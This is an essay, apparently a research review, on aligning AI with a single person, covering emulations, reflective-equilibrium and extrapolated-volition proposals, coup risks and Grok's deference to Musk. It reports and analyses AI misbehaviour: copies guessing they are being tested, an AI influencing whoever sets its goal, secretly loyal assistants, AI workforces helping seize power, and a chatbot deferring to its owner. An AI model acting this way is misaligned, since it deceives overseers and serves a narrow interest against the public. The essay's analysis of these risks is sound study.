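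Running many copies at once is just as unfamiliar. Shulman argues that groups of copies could form "superorganisms", whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Someone who makes two copies of herself and cares about both equally gets the best result if they also care about each other, so she has a reason to train them to do so. A group of 1,000 copies of Marta could become very loyal to one another. It is less clear that they would be loyal to the original Marta, who is far slower and can contribute little to their work.

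Operators can test emulations much more thoroughly than they can test people. Shulman suggests staging situations for the copies and observing the software directly. Before relying on Marta's copy, an operator could leave it alone for a simulated month, or let it find out that it has 999 duplicates, and then restart it from the same state and try again. These tests would provide the first evidence of what she does in such conditions. However, a copy might guess that it was being tested, and the tests could be cruel if it has feelings. Salamon thinks moral objections might prevent some uses of this kind.

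### Competitors that are not copies

The safest copy would run at about human speed, ask often and never change much. It would also be slower and more expensive than AI systems built without concern for whether they resemble anyone. A commenter on Wyeth's essay asks which would win, a company that uses only uploaded humans or one that builds minds from the ground up, with a working memory of a million items (a person's holds about seven) and any other ability that helps.

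Wyeth already concedes much of this. He expects emulations to use computing power less efficiently than today's training methods, and guesses that this disadvantage grows as computers improve rather than staying a constant factor. He suggests that regulators could ban reckless designs, that emulations might learn to improve themselves with almost no extra overhead, or that a small team of early emulations could intervene decisively. He thinks emulations could work out the details, but the dispute is over whether they would exist before their competitors had won. He would prefer a pause in the more dangerous kinds of AI research, during which emulated researchers could work on alignment at perhaps 100 times the normal speed. Without a pause, emulations would have to learn to make themselves smarter while keeping their values, which he calls very hard.

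Competition could also damage the copies. Shulman expects people to keep making copies until wages fall to the cost of running a copy. Even a modest gain in productivity would then let one line of copies outbid the others for computers. If an alteration made emulations more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, competitors might have to adopt it to survive.

Salamon and Shulman don't regard emulation as a permanent solution, because emulated researchers could design more advanced AI faster than human ones. Its main benefit might be more time to design careful safety measures. In Salamon's example, a country that is four years ahead in an arms race and has emulations that run 1,000 times as fast as people would have the equivalent of 4,000 years for this work. However, the emulated researchers would have to stay sane and keep their values for much of that time,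 or restart regularly from a saved state. The work that leads to emulation, such as brain imaging and computational neuroscience, could also help competitors build AI that resembles a brain without being a copy of any particular person.

Gwern's plan has a similar difficulty, which follows from an argument he uses against chatbots. Amdahl's law says that the slowest step limits how far a process can speed up. If a share h of the original work still has to go through a human at human speed, then however fast the rest becomes,

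speed-up ≤ 1 / h

Gwern wants to become 100 times as productive, which he chose as enough to keep up for a while. His model is supposed to do more than 99% of the work alone, which is consistent with that target because the limit at h = 1% is 100. But he warns that one programmer supervising ten AI agents will never be worth as much as 10,000 agents that need no supervision, and the same applies to a user with a guardian angel. To become 1,000 times as productive, she could do at most 0.1% of the work herself. As her share shrinks, she gives the model fewer answers for the same amount of work, and those answers keep it close to her.

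How much a copy's slowness matters depends on what the copy is for. If Marta wants it to trade shares or defend her computer against the best available attackers, a copy that is ten times slower than its rivals may be useless. If she is writing a history of her town, she could still use a slow assistant that asks her something on every page, because nobody is competing with her to finish first.

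## Aiming at what a person would endorse on reflection

An AI that faithfully copied the news reader would open the angry headlines at night, as she does. An AI could instead aim directly at what she would want if she knew more and thought carefully. Philosophers used this idea to explain what is good or right decades before anyone proposed it as a goal for an AI.

### Judgments, principles and an improved self

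In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described how a person can reason about ethics without a fixed starting point. She begins with her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is calm, confident and has no stake in the answer. She then looks for general principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever convinces her less, and she continues until her principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

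Suppose the news reader believes that how adults spend their evenings is their own business, but also that her brother has a problem because a gambling site keeps him up until three. She could decide that her brother is fine after all, or she could narrow her principle to habits that people are still happy with in the morning, which would exclude her own news reading.

Rawls was concerned with justice, and he left open whether two people would reach the same equilibrium. In 1986, Peter Railton used a related idea to define what is good for one person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines a "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear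 fluids, so drinking them is good for Lonnie.

The improved self gives advice rather than serving as a model to copy. In the 1990s, Michael Smith explained why using the example of a squash player who has just lost badly. A calm, rational version of him would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But the actual player is so angry that he would hit the winner with his racket if he got that close, so his ideal self would advise him to leave the court. Similarly, the news reader's ideal self might be happy with a feed that never stops, because she would put the phone down after 45 minutes anyway. But she would advise the actual woman to get a feed that pauses.

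Theories like Railton's are subjectivist, which means that what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, points out that idealising these attitudes has two different effects, removing some desires and adding others. It removes desires that rest on mistakes, as when someone wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. It adds desires for unfamiliar things, so someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit has a reason to try one if she would love it. Removing mistakes reduces a person's options, but adding desires greatly increases them, because she would love thousands of things if she knew about them. Dale Dorsey also argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be.

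Smith expects all fully rational people to want the same things in the same circumstances, whereas Railton's account of a person's good doesn't depend on this. The choice of whose reflection an AI follows hardly matters if Smith is right, but it could determine most of the outcome if he is wrong.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) turned the idea into a plan for a very powerful AI. It describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. People extrapolate each other's volitions all the time. For example, in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks for orange juice, but the fridge contains only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade.

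The plan applies this to much harder questions, roughly as follows:

1. The AI builds a model of each person's mind, perhaps from a complete readout of the brain.
2. It works out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish they were.
3. It includes how people would influence each other as they developed.
4. It checks how predictable, consistent and understandable the results are.
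5. It acts where the extrapolated wishes of humanity agree strongly enough.
6. If people would want a different procedure, the AI replaces this one.

A person's wish to be better can override their decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. The AI finds that Fred actually hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would hold that belief more strongly as he matured. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

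He uses three terms for how an extrapolation can go wrong, and all of them apply to the news reader.

| Term | Meaning | With the news reader |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The result is hard to predict or partly random | She might settle on 35, 45 or 60 minutes, depending on the conversation |
| Muddle | Her wishes contradict each other | She resents the limit when it works and regrets it when it doesn't |
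| Distance | The result is hard to explain to her as she is now | She would accept 45 minutes at once, but not a wish to replace news with something she has no concept of |

When spread and muddle are too great, the AI must leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. It also gives distant selves more power to forbid than to command. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our far-future selves value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

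Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky inserted a note calling it obsolete. He had confused a procedure for asking people what they want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He came to see some of his rules, including those about how much agreement the AI needs, as belonging mainly to the description. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds the condition that developers using the plan be extremely confident they can align an AI with a complicated target.

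### The version for one person

Yudkowsky meant the plan for all of humanity. He thought programmers had no right to a larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over whose values the AI would follow. He also considered an AI that gives every individual their own wish, and concluded that humanity could eventually choose this but should not start with it. People who started with a collective procedure could later switch to an individual one, but people who started with an individual one could not correct the programmers' rules for how individuals affect each other.

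A version for one person would keep most of the steps. The AI would model her, extrapolate what she would want, act where that was clear and otherwise wait. It would still have to model other people, because they would influence how she develops, and Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating the person she would become alone in a padded cell. But other people would matter only through that influence. Their disagreement would no longer stop the AI, even if it had made a strange error in extrapolating her.

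Some people's minds also contain too little to extrapolate from. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old doesn't wish to grow into an adult; its parents wish that for it. An AI that extrapolated only from the infant's mind might produce an extremely clever infant rather than an adult. A person with advanced dementia raises the same question of whose wishes the AI should use where the person's own are missing.

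Yudkowsky thinks people should be much more cautious than his AI about overriding what someone says they want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people are bad at predicting what others would want on reflection and like to interfere in each other's lives. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful genie needs different precautions, since obeying a foolish wish could be deadly. An assistant that manages someone's feed seems closer to the friend than to the genie.

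### Letting a simulated person define the goal

Yudkowsky's plan leaves the extrapolation to the AI, which has to decide what counts as knowing more or being a better person. Paul Christiano tried to specify a goal without making those decisions. His proposal is a form of indirect normativity, a term he takes from Nick Bostrom. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains that such approaches define an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

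The proposal works roughly like this:

1. Collect enough data about a person to define mathematically how she would respond to anything.
2. Define an imaginary situation in which she has a very powerful computer and as much time as she likes. She can do research, consult copies of herself and build tools for thinking.
3. When she has finished, she specifies how good each possible outcome is.
4. Program an AI to pursue whatever she would specify.

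The AI can reason about the simulation's likely result without running it, much as a mathematician can know things about a number without calculating all its digits. Even a fairly weak AI might conclude that she would not want everybody killed, and could act on that while it worked on the details. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offers the proposal as the first precise goal he knows of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he does not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

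Readers pointed out that reasoning about the result might be so hard that the AI would have to run the simulation after all, and that it could use up the resources of the universe on the calculation. They also noted that the AI might benefit from influencing the person who defines its goal. If she takes her predictions of its behaviour into account, the AI could have a reason to behave in ways that lead her to pick an easy goal. One remedy is to let her deliberate without any input from the AI. But she might need to reason about the AI to specify a good goal, so excluding it completely could make her answer worse.

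In 2016, Christiano described a more modular version that he calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A man called Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine. The machine answers as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so he is in effect consulting copies of himself, who consult further copies. Suppose each Hugh works for one hour and asks ten questions, and the chain stops after four levels. The number of hours that go into the answer is

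1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111

That is about 28 working weeks of thought, although no copy of Hugh works for longer than an hour. If Hugh wants to know whether to leave his job, one copy could look at his pension and another at what he enjoyed in his twenties, and each could pass parts of its question to other copies.

Each Hugh works for such a short time that he has little chance to drift from his original values or go mad from isolation. But the method works only if people can divide difficult thinking into short pieces. A man may need years to understand why he resents his father, and 1,000 copies of him, each new to the problem and given an hour, may not work it out. The copies also share his blind spots. In 2016 Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment, though he admitted it had plenty of problems. A more cautious Hugh would make the system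 safer but less capable, and it is unclear whether any Hugh could be cautious enough to make it safe and still get much done.

### Can one mind compare whole lives?

The biggest choice an improved self has to judge is what kind of life to lead. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single mind could do this with full information. To know what a life is like, the improved self would have to experience it from the inside. But what some lives are like depends partly on the person not knowing the alternatives. An improved self that remembers living in Manhattan can't have the experience of an Amish farmer who has never considered leaving.

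The adviser could live each life, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this would give her one stable point of view. She might have found the farm peaceful as a farmer but stifling when she remembered it as a New Yorker, and nothing would show which reaction should count. Her advice could also be frightening, because she might see her actual self as someone might see a version of herself with severe brain damage, and conclude that such a life isn't worth living.

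Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person always judges from a particular character. A timid woman can't fully appreciate a reckless life without becoming less timid. If she changes enough to appreciate every possible life, the actual woman may no longer have reason to accept her opinion. Horne develops this objection with an agent called Greenie, who loves nature. Her ideal selves might include a marine biologist, an investment banker who funds green technology, and a terrorist who blows up power stations. All of them start from her present desires. Yet the terrorist would horrify the conservationist, and would despise the conservationist's comfortable life.

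These arguments are much stronger against a theory of a person's whole good than against an AI that helps with particular decisions. The news reader doesn't have to live as a farmer to see that she would sleep better with 45 minutes of news. People also compare lives roughly, using memory, imagination and what others tell them, and often get useful answers. Greenie can know that she would hate office work without knowing how it compares with 10,000 other occupations. The arguments regain their strength when an AI has enough power to reshape somebody's life, because it then has to choose among the kinds of options that Sobel and Rosati consider impossible to compare.

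### The same arguments in a different order

Even on one modest question, a person may reach different conclusions depending on which argument she hears first. Suppose Ines must divide €100,000 between her family and strangers in need. She starts out undecided, at €50,000 each, and will hear two arguments. One, from Peter Singer, is that if you would ruin your clothes to save a drowning child in front of you, you should also give up luxuries to save one far away. The other is that a good sister gives her brother's troubles more weight than a stranger's.

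Assume that an argument changes the amount Ines would give to strangers by €30,000 if she is undecided or already leans towards its conclusion, but by only €10,000 if she leans against it. The table shows how much she would give.

| | Hears Singer's argument first | Hears the family argument first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| After one argument | €80,000 | €20,000 |
| After both | €70,000 | €30,000 |
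| After going through both again | €90,000 | €10,000 |

Both versions of Ines know the same facts and have heard the same arguments. When they think it all through again, in any order, they move further apart, and each would be glad that she had reflected.

Order should not matter in this way for ordinary evidence. If one test result quadruples the odds of a disease and another halves them, the odds end up doubled whichever result arrives first. The results are evidence about whether the patient has the disease, which is a fact that doesn't depend on the tests. But if what Ines should value is simply what she would conclude after reflection, the arguments are not evidence of any separate fact, so there is no obvious way to say which of the two overreacted.

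An AI could act only on what both versions of the person accept. After one round, both would give at least €30,000 to strangers and €30,000 to family, so the AI could pay these sums and leave the remaining €40,000 to her. This is sensible, but after the second round they agree on only €10,000 for each group. Averaging their choices would give each group €50,000, which is where she started. Ten arguments could be heard in 3,628,800 different orders, and somebody would still have to decide that all of them deserve equal weight.

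The rule Ines follows is invented, and real people may be less stubborn. A third argument could make her notice that she has been discounting whatever she heard second. If she would eventually reach roughly the same views whatever order she heard the arguments in, order dependence is only a practical nuisance. Whether she would is partly an empirical question, but nobody can test it for the very long reflection that Christiano and Yudkowsky have in mind.

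### Who decides what counts as ideal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is attracted to the view that a person's values are those of an idealised self, but he doubts that it can give people an authoritative answer about what they value. If a person's goal were written in one part of her brain, an engineer could read it there and wouldn't need to idealise anything. But people's desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, so the idealising procedure itself has to produce their values. The choice of procedure therefore matters a great deal, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of making it.

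One could choose the reflection procedure without consulting the person, for example by asking what she would want if she had full information. But a mind that could hold all the relevant facts would be nothing like a human's. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons he can't follow. He would rather have a field of happy puppies, but his counterpart tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He sees no clear way to decide whether the counterpart has discovered something precious or has simply become alien. Full information also doesn't settle what to do with conflicting desires.

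Ordinary life contains milder versions of this. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this considers the book brainwashing, though she would consider it insightful after reading it. She has to decide whether her idealised self should read it.

One could instead use the procedure she endorses now. This is more respectful, but she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, and she can be wrong about them. A man who trusts only his party's newspaper might choose to reflect by reading it for 1,000 years. Objecting that he wouldn't choose this if he were wiser uses an idealised self to decide how to idealise him, like asking a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle the matter with a vote under the best system. Requiring the resulting self to approve of the procedure helps very little,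 since Bob approved of becoming a conspiracy theorist.

Carlsmith considers two responses to this problem. The procedures may mostly agree in the end, or their disagreement may not matter much. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so doing that would still be a mistake for him. More generally, many idealised selves could agree about what to avoid even if they disagree about what to build. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that it should be easier for distant selves to forbid an action than to command one.

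He ultimately treats idealised selves as advisers whose authority the actual person can accept or refuse. He thinks she partly creates her values by making such choices, and that no calculation can make those choices for her. Horne similarly concludes that the actual self is free to choose which ideal self to follow. One objection is that the actual self makes mistakes, which is why people wanted an ideal self. Horne considers this objection and compares the choice to a vote among the ideal selves or to the work of a trustee who acts for them.

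If Carlsmith is right, an AI can't work out a person's final values in advance and then act on them for the rest of her life. It would have to keep coming back to her, explain where different lines of thought lead, and let her choose which to pursue. This would be slower, and it would work only as long as she understood the explanations. But it would protect people with firm convictions. Long reflection has much to offer someone who has no idea what she values, but it could lead a woman who has devoted 30 years to her patients away from what she cares about most.

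### People who can't or won't reflect well

All of these proposals assume that a person would reflect competently if she had the time. Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical side of alignment, thinks many people might not. If there are correct ways to turn muddled feelings into consistent preferences, finding them could require philosophical progress that some people couldn't make even in centuries, for example because they kept repeating the same mistake.

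She may also have no interest in reflecting. Dai suspects that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, and that people use morality partly to gain status and attack rivals. In some groups, members gain respect by refusing to reconsider their views. Given unlimited time to deliberate, such a person might start by making her current opinions permanent. Taking her out of the group might change her mind, but the designers would then have to decide which social setting is right for her reflection, and she could reach different conclusions alone, at a university or in a monastery.

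One answer is that she could ask wiser people to do the philosophy or, as Wyeth says of emulations, build an AI that can do it. He also suggests choosing the first people to emulate for their philosophical ability. Dai objects that such people would be unrepresentative. Philosophers are much more likely than the public to be atheists, for example, so many people would oppose letting them decide. And if she judges arguments poorly, she may also judge advisers poorly and choose the one who flatters her.

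Dai would prefer to pause AI development until researchers understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, and then build an AI assistant that is very competent at it. This would be the safest order if it were feasible. However, philosophers have long disagreed about their own methods, and nobody has shown that the question has an answer everybody could accept. His worry has less force for smaller decisions, because the news reader can decide when to go to sleep without solving any deep philosophical problem.

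A person's unwillingness to reflect could itself be one of their values. A farmer may think that endless self-examination makes people unhappy, and he may be right about himself. An AI that served only the wishes he would have after 100 years of self-examination would serve a man he never wanted to become. Dai's worry and the farmer's complaint conflict, because the more help a person gets to reflect well, the more the result depends on whoever provides the help.

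### What an experiment could show

Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but researchers can ask people a question, give them time or arguments, and ask again. The simplest difficulty is that people change some answers anyway. In Park and colleagues' interview study, about 20% of survey answers changed over two weeks. If 30% changed after a day of discussion and a two-week delay, perhaps only ten percentage points would be due to the discussion. To find out, researchers need a second group that waits two weeks without the discussion.

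Some people stand by choices that theorists call mistakes. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people choices that often lead to violations of a principle of expected utility theory, then showed them an argument for the principle and one against it. Most did not change their choices. In a 2022 study by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then chose between lotteries, and could revise if the two conflicted. Many changed their choices to fit the rules. People may correct themselves more readily when they see a conflict with their own standard than when somebody else offers them one, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

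This is encouraging for an AI that points out to the news reader that she reads for 110 minutes and wanted to read for 30, but less so for one that tries to discover what she would think after hearing every argument. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers about as much as other people, and also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a later study, asking participants to pause and consider other ways of presenting a case did not remove the effect. These philosophers had far more practice in reflection than most people, but the instructions to reflect were brief, and we can't tell from these studies what a month of careful thought would have done.

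A person's endorsement at the end of an experiment is also weak evidence by itself. People who talked to a flattering chatbot about a quarrel became more certain that they had been right, and they would presumably have endorsed their answers. Researchers would learn more by asking people beforehand which ways of changing their minds they would trust, and asking them again months later, once the persuasion has stopped.

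Researchers could also measure order dependence. Suppose 200 people with the news reader's habits agree to think about how long they want to spend reading news. Half first see how the reading affects their sleep and then hear the case for staying informed, and the other half get the same material in reverse order. After a day, the two groups want to read for 40 and 60 minutes on average. If a month of further thought brings those averages to 48 and 52, an AI could reasonably aim for something near 50. If the averages move to 30 and 70, further thought has made the order matter more, and an AI that predicted what one of these people would want after 1,000 years of thought would have little reason to trust the result.

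## The risks of aligning an AI with one person

Suppose an AI learns exactly what Marta, the historian, would endorse on reflection. If it answers her letters and helps with her book, hardly anyone else has a reason to object. But her town could also put the AI in charge of its 2,000 council flats. Marta thinks families who have lived there for generations should come first. A nurse who moved to the town last year would then wait longer for a flat because of values she doesn't share and never agreed to live under.

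The AI has Marta's values right in both cases, but as an assistant it can spend only her time and money, and anyone it writes to can refuse its requests, whereas the nurse can't refuse its decision about the flats. Most of the dangers of copying one person are far worse when the AI's decisions bind others. A chatbot with millions of users falls in between, because it binds none of them but can influence what they all believe.

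### A cruel or fanatical principal

The chosen person may be cruel. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) call people "malevolent" if they have very high levels of some or all of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think such people may be more common among political, military and business leaders than in the public, because people with these traits are often obsessed with power. Leaders are also the people most likely to become the principal of a powerful AI.

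A test for malevolence could help, but it would have to be very good. Suppose 1% of the public is malevolent, but 10% of the people who compete to be the principal are. Suppose also that the test detects 90% of the malevolent competitors and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. Of 1,000 competitors, 10 malevolent people and 855 others would pass. About 1.2% of those who pass would be malevolent, slightly more than the 1% in the public.

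No current test reliably reveals the character of people who are trying to hide it. Most are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann would like researchers to develop measures that people can't fake, perhaps based on brain activity. They would use these measures to screen the first people to have their brains emulated and the people whose feedback trains very capable AI. They also warn that governments could misuse such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

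Althaus and Baumann cite studies that link these traits to political extremism, including support for violence. But a fanatic doesn't have to be malevolent. A gentle man who sincerely believes that heretics will suffer forever might persecute them to save others from that fate, and he would not score as a sadist on any test.

The historical evidence that malevolent leaders cause great harm is hard to interpret. Political instability and extremist ideologies may matter more than personality, and historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders make problems such as war and corruption worse. Still, it seems clear that nobody should give a sadist an army that always obeys. Victims of a cruel person who used an AI assistant for fraud or stalking could turn to the police for help, but not if the AI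 commanded the police.

### Partiality and blind spots

Nearly everyone favours their family, their friends and people like themselves. This does limited harm when many people make decisions, because they favour different people. Suppose a tenant applies to ten landlords who decide independently, and each has a 60% chance of rejecting her. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If all ten use an AI that copies one landlord's judgment, the chance is 60%, because the AI makes the same decision about her every time.

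Partiality is mostly a good thing in a personal assistant. Marta wants hers to care more about her book than about a stranger's, and the stranger can have an assistant too. Partiality becomes a problem when the assistant competes for something scarce against people who have a much weaker assistant or none.

One person also overlooks things that others would notice. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) cites research in which Wikipedia articles with more revisions showed less bias, which suggests that editors correct each other. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, is instead written by a single language model, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Wikipedia reports in a neutral tone that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law restricting abortion, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier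 for political text put the probability that the writer supports conservatives near one for the Grokipedia sentence and near zero for the Wikipedia sentence.

One sentence doesn't prove a pattern, and the added phrase may be accurate. But Grokipedia has not reviewed users' edits since about April 2026, so a reader who notices a slant can't get it corrected by submitting an edit. Marta's assistant may also share her blind spots and fail to notice that her book leaves out the migrants who built the town's mill. A reviewer can still point this out, but the objection might have no effect if an AI with her blind spots decided which books the town's schools could use.

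### Values that nobody can replace

Societies also correct their values over time, partly because the people in charge die or lose elections. In 1950, a town might have chosen its kindest doctor as the model for an AI, and he might have believed that married women should give up their jobs. An AI that kept his values would still act on them today. Regularly restarting a copy from a saved state, which Shulman describes as a way to prevent drift, would also prevent the copy from changing its mind.

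Althaus and Baumann consider the worst case, in which someone like Hitler or Stalin has an AI that does what he wants and uploads his mind so that he never dies. His rule could then be permanent, with nobody left to restrain him.

Outdated values are much less serious in a personal assistant than in an AI that governs people, because the assistant's user can correct it or switch to another. An AI that governs people is safer if they can replace it than if its designers try to choose values that will never need replacing. However, if the AI controls the police and the army, replacing it may require its cooperation.

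### Who chooses the person

Whoever picks the principal gains power over everyone the AI governs, and may pick themselves. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. According to its summary, the people most likely to try are leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they could succeed even in established democracies.

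The online post *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Some of these people may refuse an order. An AI workforce loyal only to its leader could do their jobs without ever refusing. Aligning AI with one person would make this possible, so the danger grows as the technique improves.

The loyalty could also be secret. A company might sell a million assistants that serve their users well on ordinary days but favour its chief executive in a crisis. Together the assistants could have a great deal of power, even if each had little. Reading the training data might not reveal the problem, because models can pick up a preference from data that never mention it, an effect called subliminal learning. Nobody has shown that subliminal learning can transmit something as complex as political loyalty.

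The third danger is that a few people gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share advanced systems with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

A person who tries to seize power with AI may lose that power to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotter would have to trust the AI, because most people would oppose the plan and so couldn't help control the AI. If the AI then handed power back to the plotter, this would be evidence that the alignment had worked, but it would be a disaster for everyone else.

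### Grok and Elon Musk

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, a new version of its chatbot, and users soon found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard was the first to document this. When he asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views.

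In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanding a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Its visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". But for another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, Grok compared both sides' arguments at length despite the one-word limit.

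Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer, asked for sources representing all sides and did not tell it to consult Musk. Willison guessed that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so looked for his views when asked for its own opinion. xAI soon gave a similar explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that on 13 July the company said the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model. By 15 July, xAI had added an instruction to answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

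A version of the prompt in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also includes the instruction "Trust your own knowledge and values". But a model gets its knowledge and values from training, so the instruction would not remove any influence Musk had on that training.

If xAI's explanation is right, the company did not intend Grok to copy Musk. Grok could defer to him without having his values, because it looked up his public statements, which may differ from what he chooses or would endorse on reflection. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well a developer could deliberately align a model with one person. It does show that a model can start deferring to its owner without being told to. Users could notice this because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had learned Musk's opinions in training could have given the same answers without searching.

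xAI has also changed Grok's politics on purpose. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a user who asked about the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok named misinformation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

The New York Times tested such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions with system prompts from different dates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved over half the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a business version without these prompts was much more neutral. The prompts therefore seem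 to have caused much of the slant, though they gave Musk only partial control. He didn't need a model of his values for this, because his company writes the prompts.

Later versions of Grok have resembled Musk in some ways but not others. In November 2025, Grok ranked him above famous people in fitness and intelligence, according to The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims that Elon Musk is fitter than LeBron* (2025). Musk said users had manipulated it, but The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler-loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* notes that many of the questions were open-ended.

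In 2026, the Washington Post tested Grok 4.3 on political questions. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33% and both in 27%. On trans rights, Grok took only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes this as a sign of deliberate intervention, but a match on one topic can't establish that.

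*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion changed between two releases. The change fits Musk's public statements, but the data don't show what caused it. Grok was also the only system tested whose answers about guns mirrored the user's identity on abortion, so it may adapt to its users as well as its owner.

In a different study, researchers asked Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American election races. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, it chose Republicans in 92% of its answers through the developer interface, while the consumer app declined to choose. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that in a further test of 30 races without internet search, Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. Its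 preference for Republicans may therefore come largely from what it searches for and the sources it finds.

People use Grok much like a personal assistant, and one company can change its answers for all of them within days, though voters can ignore its advice. A newspaper owner can also impose his politics on millions of readers. But a chatbot's slant may take longer to notice, because each user has a private conversation, while a newspaper's readers all see the same article.

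### The case for a single principal

Aligning an AI with several people is hard even if all of them are reasonable. Suppose the AI has to decide what to build on an empty plot, and three residents rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Pool |
| Bilal | Library | Pool | Park |
| Chloe | Pool | Park | Library |

Two of the three people prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. Whatever the AI builds, a majority would rather have something else. An AI that serves only Ana would build the park.

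Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024) list further problems with combining people's preferences. Doing so takes too much computation, gives people a reason to misstate what they want, and may not produce a result that is good for them. But they also doubt that matching preferences works for one person, whose preferences change over time and conflict across situations. Aligning an AI with Ana alone avoids her disagreement with Bilal, but what she plans on Sunday still conflicts with what she does on Monday.

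Serving one person can also respect her autonomy. If Marta wants to spend her savings on a book that 12 people will read, her assistant should not refuse because most of the town would rather she repaired her roof. Few people object to lawyers working for their own clients, as long as the other side can have a lawyer too. However, Marta's right to run her own life does not entitle her to decide where the nurse lives.

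Someone who favours aligning an AI with one person could answer the worry about power by proposing that everyone have such an AI. A cruel man's assistant would then face the assistants of everyone he tried to harm, and no single person's blind spots would decide everything. Competing companies, courts and newspapers limit each other in a similar way today. Davidson and colleagues' proposals to share advanced AI and use several providers could help preserve such checks.

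But people could check each other only if their assistants were independent and similarly powerful. A million assistants with the same secret loyalty would provide no check. If one person's AI was much more capable than the others, or could attack before they could respond, it might overpower them. Young children, future generations and animals couldn't instruct an assistant, so somebody would have to represent them.

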